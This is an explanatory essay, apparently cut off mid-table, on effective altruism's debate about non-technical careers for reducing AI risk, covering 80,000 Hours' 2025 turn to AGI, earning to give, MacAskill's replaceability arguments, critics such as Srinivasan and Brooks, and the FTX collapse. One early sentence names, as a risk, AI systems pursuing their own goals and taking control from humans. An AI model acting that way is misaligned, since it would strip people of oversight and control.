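# Effective altruism's debate over careers outside technical research for reducing AI risk

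## What is the debate about, and who takes part in it?

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a social movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and donors who compared charities by their results. William MacAskill, one of the founders, defined it in Mounk's interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* as taking the world's big problems seriously and asking what you, as one person, can best do about them. He expected few people to object to that idea. The disputes are about what follows from it, above all which problems, charities and careers should come first.

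Careers became central early on. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, both then at Oxford, wanted to know the odds of becoming a member of the British Parliament, for example, or how many lives a doctor saves. They soon found that nobody had looked into these questions, as their colleague Rob Wiblin told Conn in *Choosing a Career to Tackle the World's Biggest Problems* (2017). In 2011 they founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, to research them properly and give the results away. The name refers to the hours in a career, which the Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* (2026) calculates as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Few people will give away anything worth as much as that time. The case for special advice also depends on careers differing hugely in how much good they do, since otherwise it would hardly matter which decent job an altruist took. 80,000 Hours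 (2026) says that they do differ this much, and that ordinary careers advice rarely compares them.

The concern about AI came from the same habit of comparison. Wiblin described the steps to Conn: money goes further in poor countries than in rich ones, farm animals get very little help, and most of the people anyone could help have not been born yet, so a disaster from which civilisation never recovered would outweigh almost everything else. Many effective altruists now think advanced AI is the most likely source of such a disaster. AI systems might pursue goals of their own and take control from humans, a small group might use AI to seize power, or someone might use it to design a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours adds that only a few thousand people work on these dangers, and that governments are still writing the rules.

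Some of those few thousand are technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Most people cannot do that work well, and the debate is about what they should do instead to reduce AI risk.

### The terms of the argument

Three ideas come up in nearly every contribution, and a food bank can illustrate all of them. One is the *marginal value* of a volunteer, which is what one extra person adds, given who is there already. Suppose the food bank has twelve volunteers sorting tins on a Saturday and one van driver. A thirteenth sorter would save the others a few minutes, while a second driver would reach a housing estate that gets no deliveries. The extra sorter's marginal value is low and the extra driver's is high, although the food bank needs sorting as much as driving.

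Suppose you become the second driver and deliver forty parcels. If a neighbour would otherwise have taken the van and delivered thirty, your *counterfactual impact* is ten parcels, plus any good the neighbour does with the free Saturday. If nobody else would have driven, it is all forty. *Personal fit* is how well you are likely to do the job compared with the others who might do it. A nervous driver with no sense of direction may do more good sorting tins, even if drivers are scarce.

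The calculation for a career has the same form, but nobody can observe the figures that go into it. For example, a person who gets a job never learns how well the runner-up would have done it. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how to estimate these figures.

### Who speaks, and who pays

80,000 Hours has the largest audience. It runs a website, a podcast, a video channel, one-to-one advising, a headhunting service and a job board, and had grown to 50 staff by its *Half-year update* for late 2025. Until April 2025 it was part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. It then moved into two British entities with their own boards. On its newsletter page, 80,000 Hours claims to have supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers towards AI risk. This figure does not show how many of them would have done so anyway.

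80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to its *Our donors* list. More than £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, and no other donor on the list gave more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its life it was called Open Philanthropy, and older contributions to the debate use that name. When it changed its name in November 2025, it said it had directed more than $4 billion to good causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

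The same funder also pays for some of the groups that 80,000 Hours encourages people to join, as Luisa Rodriguez, a host of its podcast, disclosed when she recommended them (Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*). The funder also advertises its own vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, below a disclaimer from 80,000 Hours about the funding. 80,000 Hours is open about these ties, and they don't show that the funding determines its advice. But they do mean that when the adviser, the employers and the funder agree on what the field lacks, their opinions are not independent.

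Smaller advisers include Probably Good, which gives career advice across many problems; Animal Advocacy Careers, which covers work for animals; and Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk. Among the groups that hire, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Encode and the Secure AI Project press for state laws in the United States, while the Midas Project informs the public about what AI companies are doing. The AI companies themselves hire far more people, and whether anyone worried about AI should work for them is a separate dispute.

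Much of the debate takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site, where staff of these organisations answer critics in the comments. This makes the debate unusually easy to follow, but it also means the evidence for a claim is often a post by someone with a stake in it.

### The jobs at issue

The present menu of career reviews on the 80,000 Hours site has sixteen leading paths. Eight concern AI directly:

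- governance and policy
- technical safety research
- fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and training them
- security, which includes keeping thieves away from AI models
- hardware
- safety and governance work related to China
- macrostrategy, or research on the largest questions about how the arrival of advanced AI might go
- advocacy

The other eight are journalism, pandemic prevention, founding organisations, earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income), fieldbuilding for effective altruism, nuclear security, operations management and US electoral politics. Operations management covers all the work that keeps an organisation running, such as payroll and hiring.

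Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew up a shorter table in 2023. Research and engineering came first, then information security. He marked several other rows as suitable for generalists, including government and think tanks, political campaigns, and jobs at AI companies outside safety and security, which he said had major drawbacks as well as advantages. Attention has since shifted. Karnofsky had no row for journalism, advocacy or operations, treated spreading the message mainly as something to do alongside another job, and saw few obvious places to donate. Each of these now has its own review. General jobs at AI companies, which had a row in 2023, have no heading on the present menu.

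In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, Avital Morris suggests choosing among these roles by starting from what other people already ask you for help with. Good writers might look at communications, people who run events or teams well might look at operations or fieldbuilding, and those who can get things done in a bureaucracy might try governance or electoral politics. Morris had once assumed that the field wanted only technical talent and money, and studied medieval history instead. Morris has since met people who gave up technical roles because they thought communications, policy, fieldbuilding or operations needed them more, though this evidence is anecdotal. A junior academic who turns to AI safety will probably damage their chances of an academic job, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, whereas a tenured professor can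 bring an established reputation to the new subject.

### From general advice to advice about AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it kept advising people on many others. In March 2025 it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Its staff now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms about AI were still unsettled, so people who moved quickly could help shape them, and 80,000 Hours believed it could get more people to do so.

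80,000 Hours changed its articles more than its advising or job board. Its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI, and the job board could keep listing other jobs with little effort, though it would set a higher bar for them. Writing about other topics took time away from AI, so 80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It kept existing pages on those topics online but promoted them less.

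Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours' staff changed the date in the first reason from "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. They explained in a footnote that they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they thought neither was more likely than not. The case for focusing more on AGI does not depend on the exact year, but it weakens the later AGI is expected, because people then have longer to prepare and other problems have longer to matter.

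A commenter named Rocky made the fullest objection under the Forum announcement. She found 80,000 Hours' new direction convincing in itself but wanted it to have a new name. She argued that 80,000 Hours had built up its reputation, search ranking and readers' trust over thirteen years, and that no young organisation could quickly replace it as an adviser to people drawn to many different problems. To those who accept short timelines, she argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

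In its reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that the loss was real and that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important. It said a separate site was still possible, but the decision was about its existing staff and website. The website did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, so leaving it unchanged would have misrepresented their views to readers. This is a good answer to the charge of abandoning a brand, but a weaker one to the worry about newcomers, because a student cannot get help working through a decision from an old article. 80,000 Hours pointed newcomers to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and said there was room for new organisations.

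Others objected to how the change was made. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated complained that it came without warning or consultation. BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with the help of 80,000 Hours' coaching, and thought that a few months' notice would have let other advisers prepare to fill the gap. One commenter replied that the most influential people in effective altruism had always favoured AI, that the announcement only made this official, and that young people were better off knowing it. BiologyTranslated partly accepted this. Another commenter, although they disagreed with the new strategy, thought an independent organisation didn't owe anyone a vote and doubted that notice would have achieved much.

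Part of the debate is about what neutrality means. 80,000 Hours calls itself "cause-neutral", meaning that it would switch to another problem if it came to believe that problem was more pressing. BiologyTranslated had valued it as a place where a beginner could look through many problems before choosing one. An adviser can be willing to switch problems and still be of little use to a beginner who wants to compare them.

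The 80,000 Hours job board followed in July 2026. It stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept the junior ones, largely in the hope that people would learn skills there and later use them in AI. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager said that AI had progressed faster than he expected that year, and answered several objections. One was that some people are better suited to other work. He replied that fit usually depends on the type of role and seldom on the problem, since every field needs operations and communications. This is plausible for an accountant, but much less so for a malaria specialist with twenty years of contacts. He also reported that 88% of the board's users clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, while 8% clicked only or mostly on others. But the count starts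 after the 2025 announcement, so it leaves out anyone the announcement had already driven away. The manager acknowledged that the decision could be wrong, and linked to the Effective Altruism Opportunity Board and other boards that still list the jobs 80,000 Hours dropped.

80,000 Hours appealed to a wider range of people as it narrowed the range of problems it focused on. In May 2026 Penguin Random House published Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, a new edition of the organisation's career guide with two added chapters on AI. Todd told an interviewer that readers don't need to be technical to help (Qureshi). He compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He still ranked loss of control over AI among the most important and neglected risks, but a change on that scale also raises questions about who holds power and what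 legal standing AI systems should have, and machine-learning researchers have no special expertise in these questions. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful, many named operations as a bottleneck, and Todd added communications and government. He did not ask everyone to plan around the shortest AI timeline. A new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official, so the graduate may have more reason to spend some years building skills first.

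The advice has changed direction several times in fifteen years. 80,000 Hours, which began in 2011, was at first best known for earning to give. In 2015 it said that only a small proportion of people should do this long term, and in 2016 it ranked AI first on its list of problems. By 2018 it was calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. Karnofsky's 2023 table listed government and political jobs alongside research. 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in March 2025 and cut back its job board in July 2026, two months after Todd's book came out. On 30 November 2026, Rodriguez asked listeners who could work on AI safety to apply for several jobs before Christmas.

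## Why would someone take a well-paid job in order to give the money away?

Earning to give, the idea for which 80,000 Hours first became known, is older than effective altruism. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached in the eighteenth century that people should gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. Friedrich Engels worked in textile manufacturing to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* mentions both men as forerunners. William MacAskill added the claim that an altruistic graduate would usually do more good by earning to give than by working for a charity.

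He made the case to philosophers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) and to general readers in the Quartz article *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*. He announced the article in *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (2013), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, where he had floated the idea a year earlier. Julia Wise recalled in *Snapshot of a career choice 10 years ago* that effective altruists had far less money then and talked much more about donating than about direct work.

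### The argument, premise by premise

MacAskill asked which career a person has most reason to choose insofar as they want to help others, not which career anyone is obliged to choose. His more modest conclusion, the Weak Claim, is that a well-paid and morally innocuous career is typically a better choice than one in the charity sector. He calls a career innocuous if there is no strong moral reason against it apart from its consequences, and his examples include engineering, pharmacy, private medicine, actuarial work and entrepreneurship.

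MacAskill's paper gives the example of a graduate called Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country, on an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. She lives on $50,000 either way, but in the second job her donations pay for two charity workers at that salary, one to fill her place and one more. In the Quartz article, MacAskill put typical lifetime earnings at over $10 million in finance and about $2.5 million in nonprofits, so a financier who gave away half could pay for two nonprofit careers and still live on twice as much as a nonprofit worker.

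These figures make the argument look slightly stronger than it is. An employee costs a charity more than their salary, and MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that reliable data on lifetime earnings were hard to find and that the gap between median earnings might well be less than threefold.

Donating is also more flexible than working for a charity. Sophie can work for only a few charities in her life, and probably not for the best one, but she can donate to any of them. MacAskill cited an estimate by the Disease Control Priorities Project that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme. At that ratio, she would do more good by funding the best programme than by working for the median one, even if she could donate only half as much as a charity worker earns. Over thirty years she should also expect new evidence about which problems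 matter most, and redirecting a donation from poverty to green technology is much easier than redirecting a career.

The last premise is about who would take each job if Sophie didn't. The charity would hire someone nearly as good, so part of the benefit of her work there would have happened without her. The high-paying employer would also find someone else, but that person would probably keep the money. MacAskill wrote in Quartz that the average American household donates less than 5% of its income, and that richer households give a smaller share.

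MacAskill then multiplied these effects together. He guessed, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Her donations would then produce twenty times the output of the charity job. Half of the job's output would have happened without her, so he concluded that she would make forty times the difference as a donor (20 ÷ 0.5).

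The factor of ten accounts for most of the estimated advantage of donating, and it is the easiest to dispute. It compares a donor who chooses the charity carefully with a worker who does not. For a graduate who could get a job at one of the best charities, that factor would disappear, and the advantage would fall from forty to four. If she was also so good at the job that the charity could find nobody comparable, it would fall to two. If she could then afford to fund only one worker, donating would have no advantage. So the argument is strong for somebody with high earning power and an offer from a middling charity, and weak for somebody with low earning power and an offer from one of the best.

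The argument also assumes that charities can use money to hire good staff. MacAskill said in Quartz that the charitable sector was "people-rich but money-poor", but gave no figures. If a charity has money but can't find anyone suitable to hire, another donation won't get it another worker. He acknowledged that if everyone followed his advice, there would be no charity workers left to fund, and wrote that the argument works only because the rich mostly keep their wealth.

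### Working in a harmful industry

A pharmacist who donates half her salary raises few moral objections. MacAskill went further and made what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often better to give through a morally controversial career than through an innocuous one that pays less. He had in mind careers in oil, arms manufacturing and some kinds of finance, such as wheat speculation that destabilizes food prices for the poor. He excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing, drug dealing and child trafficking.

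The obvious objection is that it is wrong to harm some people in order to help others. Philosophers often illustrate this with a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. MacAskill replied that Sophie's case is different, because if she refuses the job at the oil company, someone else will do it and just as much carbon dioxide will be emitted. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He thought that well-informed victims of climate change would ask her to accept it.

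Financial trading was harder for him to defend, since a trader makes different trades from the person she displaces and so harms different people. He relied on the distinction between harm that someone intends and harm that someone only foresees. Many people accept that an air force may bomb a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die, if the benefit is much greater than the harm. He also argued that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why we admire Oskar Schindler, who deliberately mismanaged the factories he ran for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

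The Schindler case does refute that blanket rule, but it lends much less support to a career in commodities, since Schindler could protect people only because he ran the factories, while a trader's donations could equally come from another well-paid job. The oil example works only if the company would otherwise have found an equally productive employee. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan reported that he and his colleagues had since backed away from such assumptions, because there are good economic reasons to think that a person who goes into banking adds to the number of bankers. He no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm. 80,000 Hours also backed away from its earlier assumptions about replacement in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015).

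The Strong Claim also needs a calculation of how large the harm is, which MacAskill did not provide. A critic on Practical Ethics quoted a man named Allen, who said he had worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Allen thought the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate more than they had ever made to undo the damage they had caused, but he offered no calculation either.

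### Integrity

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some objections to a job have nothing to do with its effects. In his example, George, who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons, is offered a job making them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make more weapons. Williams held that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate the commitments that make him who he is.

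MacAskill granted this about George and argued that most graduates are not like him. Many have no deep commitment against finance or oil, and some are still working out their commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may feel revulsion at oil companies because people who work for them usually make climate change worse. If she could do more to fight climate change by working for one and donating her pay, integrity would require her to get over the revulsion. MacAskill's model was Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm and kept it for the sake of communism.

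The philosopher Amia Srinivasan rejected this way of thinking. She wrote that people shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages or profit from exploited labour even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". In her view, MacAskill considered only what gets done and ignored who does it.

The two sides differ over why people object to harmful work. MacAskill is right that someone who objects to oil companies only because of what they do to the climate should weigh her donations against that harm. But if she also thinks that she herself should not take part, she is not making a mistake about consequences, and his reply does not answer her objection. He assumed that the campaigner objected only to the consequences. None of this counts against the pharmacist, so this part of the debate weakened the Weak Claim much less than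 the Strong Claim.

### Character and drifting values

In 2013 the Washington Post profiled Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm to earn money to donate. LessWrong readers discussed the article, *Join Wall Street. Save the World*. David Brooks responded in the New York Times that people grow to resemble what they do all day, and that Trigg would become "more hedge fund, less malaria". Brooks also warned against treating one's own life merely as a means, and thought that someone who cared most about dying children in Africa or Bangladesh should probably go there.

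80,000 Hours quoted these passages in its reply. It agreed that corruption was a worry and cited psychology research, which Brooks had not, showing how strongly people's social groups influence them. A donor could respond by choosing a firm with some altruistic colleagues, seeing other altruists after work and publicly announcing the intention to donate. 80,000 Hours answered Brooks's other objections more bluntly, claiming that hundreds of people would die of malaria if Trigg stopped giving and asking whether the depth of his soul mattered more than that. This is a fair answer to the complaint about means and ends, since the people with malaria are ends in themselves too. Brooks's prediction about Trigg's future values is empirical, and nobody had the evidence to test it.

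MacAskill had considered the same danger in his paper, along with the possibility that altruists would burn out in jobs they hated or lack the ruthlessness to get them. He suggested a public promise, visits to the projects one funds, or even a legally binding deed. He also proposed that graduates try a lucrative career for a year or two to see how they cope, because they could easily move to a charity afterwards. That move may be harder than he thought for someone who has got used to the salary.

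80,000 Hours says it initially worried a lot that people would never get round to donating, but has since seen many stick to their plans. It gives no figures, and people who stop donating have little reason to tell their careers adviser, so it is still unknown how often high earners abandon their plans to give. Donating every year limits the loss, because someone who loses interest at forty has already given away the money from their twenties and thirties. Someone who loses interest while still building a fortune to donate later will have given nothing.

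### Politics and institutions

Srinivasan's larger complaint was that effective altruism doesn't address the causes of poverty. She wrote that MacAskill's book hardly mentions trade, debt, war, imperialism or the exploitation of labour, and that the movement doesn't "try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". Earning to give is easy to criticise on these grounds, since the donor takes a place near the top of an unequal economy and gives part of their earnings to people at the bottom.

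Srinivasan conceded that nothing in principle stops an effective altruist from supporting radical change, and she brought up Engels herself. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics by estimating that students like her had a one in thirty chance of becoming an MP, and from this he calculated an expected value of £8 million. But Srinivasan asked how anyone could do such a sum for a revolution, whose outcome would be a society nobody can yet describe. She argued that such calculations add less to ordinary judgement the more political the problem is.

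The defenders' main reply is that money can pay for political work. MacAskill wrote that his argument holds for almost any cause, "even anti-capitalism". In 2013, Reihan Salam suggested in the National Review that earning to give suited conservatives because it puts private action ahead of government. 80,000 Hours answered that nearly everyone it knew who was earning to give would gladly see governments transfer money to the poor effectively. It now responds to the related charge that a high-paying job endorses a bad system by saying that giving away 20% or 50% of one's income also signals dissatisfaction with what the system produces.

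Donors are free to fund political change, but Srinivasan's point about method still holds, because a donor who wants measurable results will tend to choose bed nets over tax reform, even if tax reform would do more. Her criticism therefore applies more to how effective altruists choose what to fund than to the decision to earn the money.

### The revision of 2015

In July 2015 MacAskill asked his colleagues at 80,000 Hours what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if they were open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. He and a colleague named Roman said 15%, Benjamin Todd said 20%, and Rob Wiblin said 10%. 80,000 Hours (2015) published the answers to correct the belief that earning to give was its main advice, but warned that this was only a straw poll. It wanted most of the remaining graduates to go into policy, politics, research, entrepreneurship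 or direct work.

MacAskill gave several reasons for the change:

- Effective altruist organisations mostly said they were shorter of talent than of money.
- Some of those earning to give did so well that each could already pay for several people's work.
- Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, intended to spend most of its billions over the next thirty to forty years and would need capable people to spend them well.
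- Promising ideas were finding funders. Research on the responsible development of AI had been obscure a couple of years earlier, and it now had millions from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.
- Many altruists would be happy only in an ordinary high-earning career, so those who were open to anything should do something that fewer people were willing to do.

Most of Sophie's argument still holds despite the points in this list. A good salary can still pay for more than one worker, and donations are as easy to redirect as ever. But the supply of money relative to people had changed. MacAskill added that the shortage of talent might be temporary, and that anyone who cared most about global poverty and favoured direct cash transfers should probably want more than 10% of people to earn to give.

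MacAskill also regretted how 80,000 Hours had marketed earning to give. It had often used the idea to illustrate its advice, and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to write about little else. Earning to give was simpler and more memorable than its other recommendations, and MacAskill said he had not realised how firmly it would stick. He denied any intent to mislead, and 80,000 Hours had said in its reply to Brooks that the path was best for only a fraction of people. But readers of the Quartz article, which told people who wanted to save the world to go and work on Wall Street, could hardly have known this.

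Not everyone accepted the new figure. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%, partly because each person doing direct work seemed to need so much funding, though he said he was not confident. MacAskill noted in *Should you switch away from earning to give* that only 10% of those at an effective altruism conference planned to earn to give in the long term, below his own figure of 15%. In an informal survey there, organisations reported being, on average, only slightly shorter of people than of money, so the evidence for a talent shortage was weaker than the July post had suggested.

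Some readers then overcorrected, according to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, and concluded that earning to give was a poor choice for almost everyone, although 80,000 Hours still thought it was best for a substantial number of people. MacAskill had tried to prevent this by saying that far too few people outside effective altruism considered earning to give.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

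The most famous person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill met him in 2012 and was impressed by his moral motivation and his interest in the idea, if an automated summary by Summify of a later interview with MacAskill is accurate. Bankman-Fried later founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with the stated aim of giving the profits away. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen introduced him, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, as perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, called him the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Bankman-Fried had donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career, and the organization had featured him in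 its article on earning to give.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Bankman-Fried's case weakens MacAskill's 2013 defense of controversial jobs, which rested partly on the claim that someone else would do them anyway. That may be true of an employee, but a founder creates his own position, and without Bankman-Fried there would have been no FTX for customers to lose money in. Yet MacAskill had listed entrepreneurship among the innocuous careers. The remedies for corruption would not have helped much either, since they were meant for people who stop giving. According to the same Summify account, Bankman-Fried had promised to donate 99% of his wealth and had given away more than $100 million by late 2022. The critics had worried that a rich altruist would keep the money, but had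 said much less about the risk that he would go on giving while his customers' deposits disappeared.

FTX's collapse is weak evidence about salaried donors, since an actuary who gives away a third of her income has no customers' deposits to take and no fortune to protect. It also does not settle whether altruism led Bankman-Fried into fraud or merely gave him a good reputation while he committed it. Both answers are uncomfortable for his advisers, who either encouraged a sincere person down a dangerous path or failed to notice that he was insincere.

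MacAskill wrote on Twitter within days that if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had committed fraud, they had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. On 17 November, 80,000 Hours put a note at the top of its podcast interview with Bankman-Fried, saying that it had presented him as a positive example and, "to say the least", no longer endorsed doing so. It later wrote in its article on earning to give that its staff had felt betrayed and shaken, and ashamed of having promoted him. It added that he was wrong "on any view" if he had told himself that the rewards justified the risks.

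In April 2024, MacAskill again discussed the logic of earning to give with Harris, in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*. According to a listener called JWS, who summarised the conversation in a comment under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024), MacAskill said that FTX had not made him reconsider the principles of effective altruism, and Harris compared people who rejected the movement over Bankman-Fried to people who reject vegetarianism because of Hitler's diet. The comparison is too generous, because Hitler's diet had nothing to do with his crimes, whereas Bankman-Fried said that he was getting rich in order to give, and effective altruists had held him up as proof that the plan worked. MacAskill has also discussed the case with Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking and, in November 2025, with Yascha Mounk in Persuasion.

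### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours published its article on earning to give in September 2014 and lists its last update as March 2023, though in 2026 the text still described Bankman-Fried as facing charges. The article is much more cautious than MacAskill's paper. It counts people as earning to give only if they take a better-paid job than they otherwise would have, believe the job is morally neutral or positive, and donate a large part of the extra income, typically 20–50% of their whole salary, to highly effective organisations that are short of money. This definition abandons the Strong Claim, and 80,000 Hours now tells readers not to take a harmful job for the sake of the donations, even if they think the good would outweigh the harm. It adds that anyone who believes they are the exception is almost certainly wrong.

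It doesn't regard earning to give as typically the best option, but thinks it most worth considering for people who are a good fit for a high-earning job, who want to build skills there for later use, who are very unsure which problems matter most, or who want to help a field that needs money more than talent. It also suits people who are already in a well-paid career and don't want to leave, or who have found no suitable direct work. Readers who are unsure can ask an organisation they admire whether it would rather hire them or receive, say, $30,000 a year from them. This is a better test than any general ratio, although few graduates know what they will earn in ten years, and few charities will tell a keen applicant that they would prefer a donation.

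80,000 Hours is undecided about people who set out to become extremely rich. A few of them might give more than everyone else on this path combined, but the temptation to protect their wealth by unethical means grows as they get richer. It recommends that they find advisers who are willing to object, set up formal corporate governance, and plan in advance how to hand decisions about the money to others.

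Its main example is now Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who earned about $250,000 a year at Google and gave away half. He and his wife, Julia Wise, donated roughly $2 million over thirteen years. Half of that went to charities recommended by GiveWell, and Kaufman estimated that it had saved about 200 lives, at about $5,000 each. In 2022 he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is building a system to detect new pandemics in wastewater. The couple still donate a significant part of their income, but they now expect to do most of their good through their work.

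## If you turn a job down, will someone else do it as well?

The case for donating assumed that a charity could replace Sophie with someone nearly as good. In MacAskill's example, she saves ten lives a week as a charity worker and her replacement would save nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. On this simple view of replaceability, your impact in a job is your output minus that of the runner-up, who would get the job if you turned it down. This view favours earning to give, because whoever took the well-paid job in your place would probably donate very little.

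MacAskill used very different figures for the size of this correction. In the example, 90% of the good would have happened without Sophie. He assumed only 50% when he estimated that a typical graduate could do forty times as much good by donating. Using 90% would have raised that estimate to two hundred times. He acknowledged in a footnote that replacement could be considerably more complicated. He set the complications aside because they did not affect his philosophical point, though they can still change which job somebody should take.

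### What happens to the runner-up

On the simple view, the runner-up drops out of the calculation once you get the job. In reality she goes and does something else, and if she cares about the same problems as you, it may be nearly as useful. There may also be no acceptable runner-up, in which case the post stays empty if you turn it down. To include both possibilities, let

- *a* be what you would achieve in the job
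- *b* be what the runner-up would achieve in it
- *r* be what the runner-up would achieve elsewhere
- *p* be the chance that the post would stay empty without you
- *x* be what you would achieve if you did something else

If you take the job, the two of you achieve *a* + *r* between you. If you turn it down, you achieve *x*, while the runner-up achieves *r* if the post stays empty and *b* if she fills it. The difference you make by accepting is therefore:

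difference = *a* + *r* − [*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*b*] − *x*

In an invented example where *a* = 100, *b* = 80, *r* = 50, *p* = 0.5 and *x* = 30, accepting the job gives a total of 150. Declining it gives 30 from you and an average of 65 from the runner-up, so accepting produces 55 more.

The formula is easier to read when rearranged as *a* − *x* − (1 − *p*)(*b* − *r*). You gain 70 by taking the job instead of your alternative. The runner-up would have done 30 better in this job than elsewhere, and there was a 50% chance she would have got it, so you subtract 15.

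On the simple view, you would have turned the job down because taking it was worth only 20 (100 − 80) and your alternative was worth 30. The formula gives the same result, −10 (20 − 30), if the post is certain to be filled and the runner-up would achieve nothing elsewhere. So the simple view is correct only in a special case, which is unlikely when the other applicants are altruists too.

The table shows how the difference changes with *p* and *x*, keeping the other invented numbers fixed.

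| Chance the post stays empty | *x* = 30 | *x* = 60 | *x* = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 25 | −5 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Each extra point of value in the alternative reduces the difference by one point. The chance that the post would stay empty matters less here, and how much it matters depends on the runner-up. If the runner-up would do equally well elsewhere, it makes no difference whether she would have got the job. The loss from an empty post can be far more than 30 if the job controls other resources, which is why some people worry that unfilled grantmaking posts leave money unspent.

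Benjamin Todd made a similar point in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a 2020 80,000 Hours interview with his colleague Arden Koehler. If somebody else would certainly have done the job, taking it frees that person for other work, whereas if nobody would have, everything you achieve in it is extra. Koehler objected that this fails when good jobs are scarce. If there were only a hundred great jobs and you took the last one, the runner-up would have little useful work to do instead. Todd agreed that you would then be more replaceable, but said the runner-up could always earn to give. In the worked example, reducing *r* from 50 to 0 cuts the difference from 55 to 30.

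Todd also thought the best candidate was often much better than the next, even among hundreds of applicants. This can happen if a few people are far more productive than everyone else, because even a large pool may contain only one or two of them. But applications and interviews are imperfect evidence, so the real gap between the top two will usually be smaller than it appears to the employer.

The formula still leaves out most of the chain of vacancies. If the runner-up takes a job elsewhere, she displaces another applicant, who displaces somebody else. Todd called this the "Iteration Effect" in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), and argued that a proper analysis had to consider every step. If your own alternative, *x*, is a job that someone else wants, part of its output would also happen without you.

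### Can one more applicant create a job?

The formula also leaves out wages. An extra applicant lowers wages slightly, so employers may hire more people. MacAskill and Todd asked a contributor to work out how large this effect is, and 80,000 Hours published the answer as *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014).

In the textbook model of supply and demand, one more entrant adds between zero and one job to an occupation. Suppose that when hourly pay falls by a dollar, employers create three jobs and one worker leaves for another occupation. One new entrant then lowers pay by 25 cents, which creates three quarters of a job and drives out a quarter of a worker. If three workers left for every job created, the entrant would add only a quarter of a job. These fractions are averages. Most entrants change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to hire an extra person.

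The contributor applied the model to several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Jobs added per entrant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training places for British barristers and doctors | Close to 0 | The number of places is nearly fixed |
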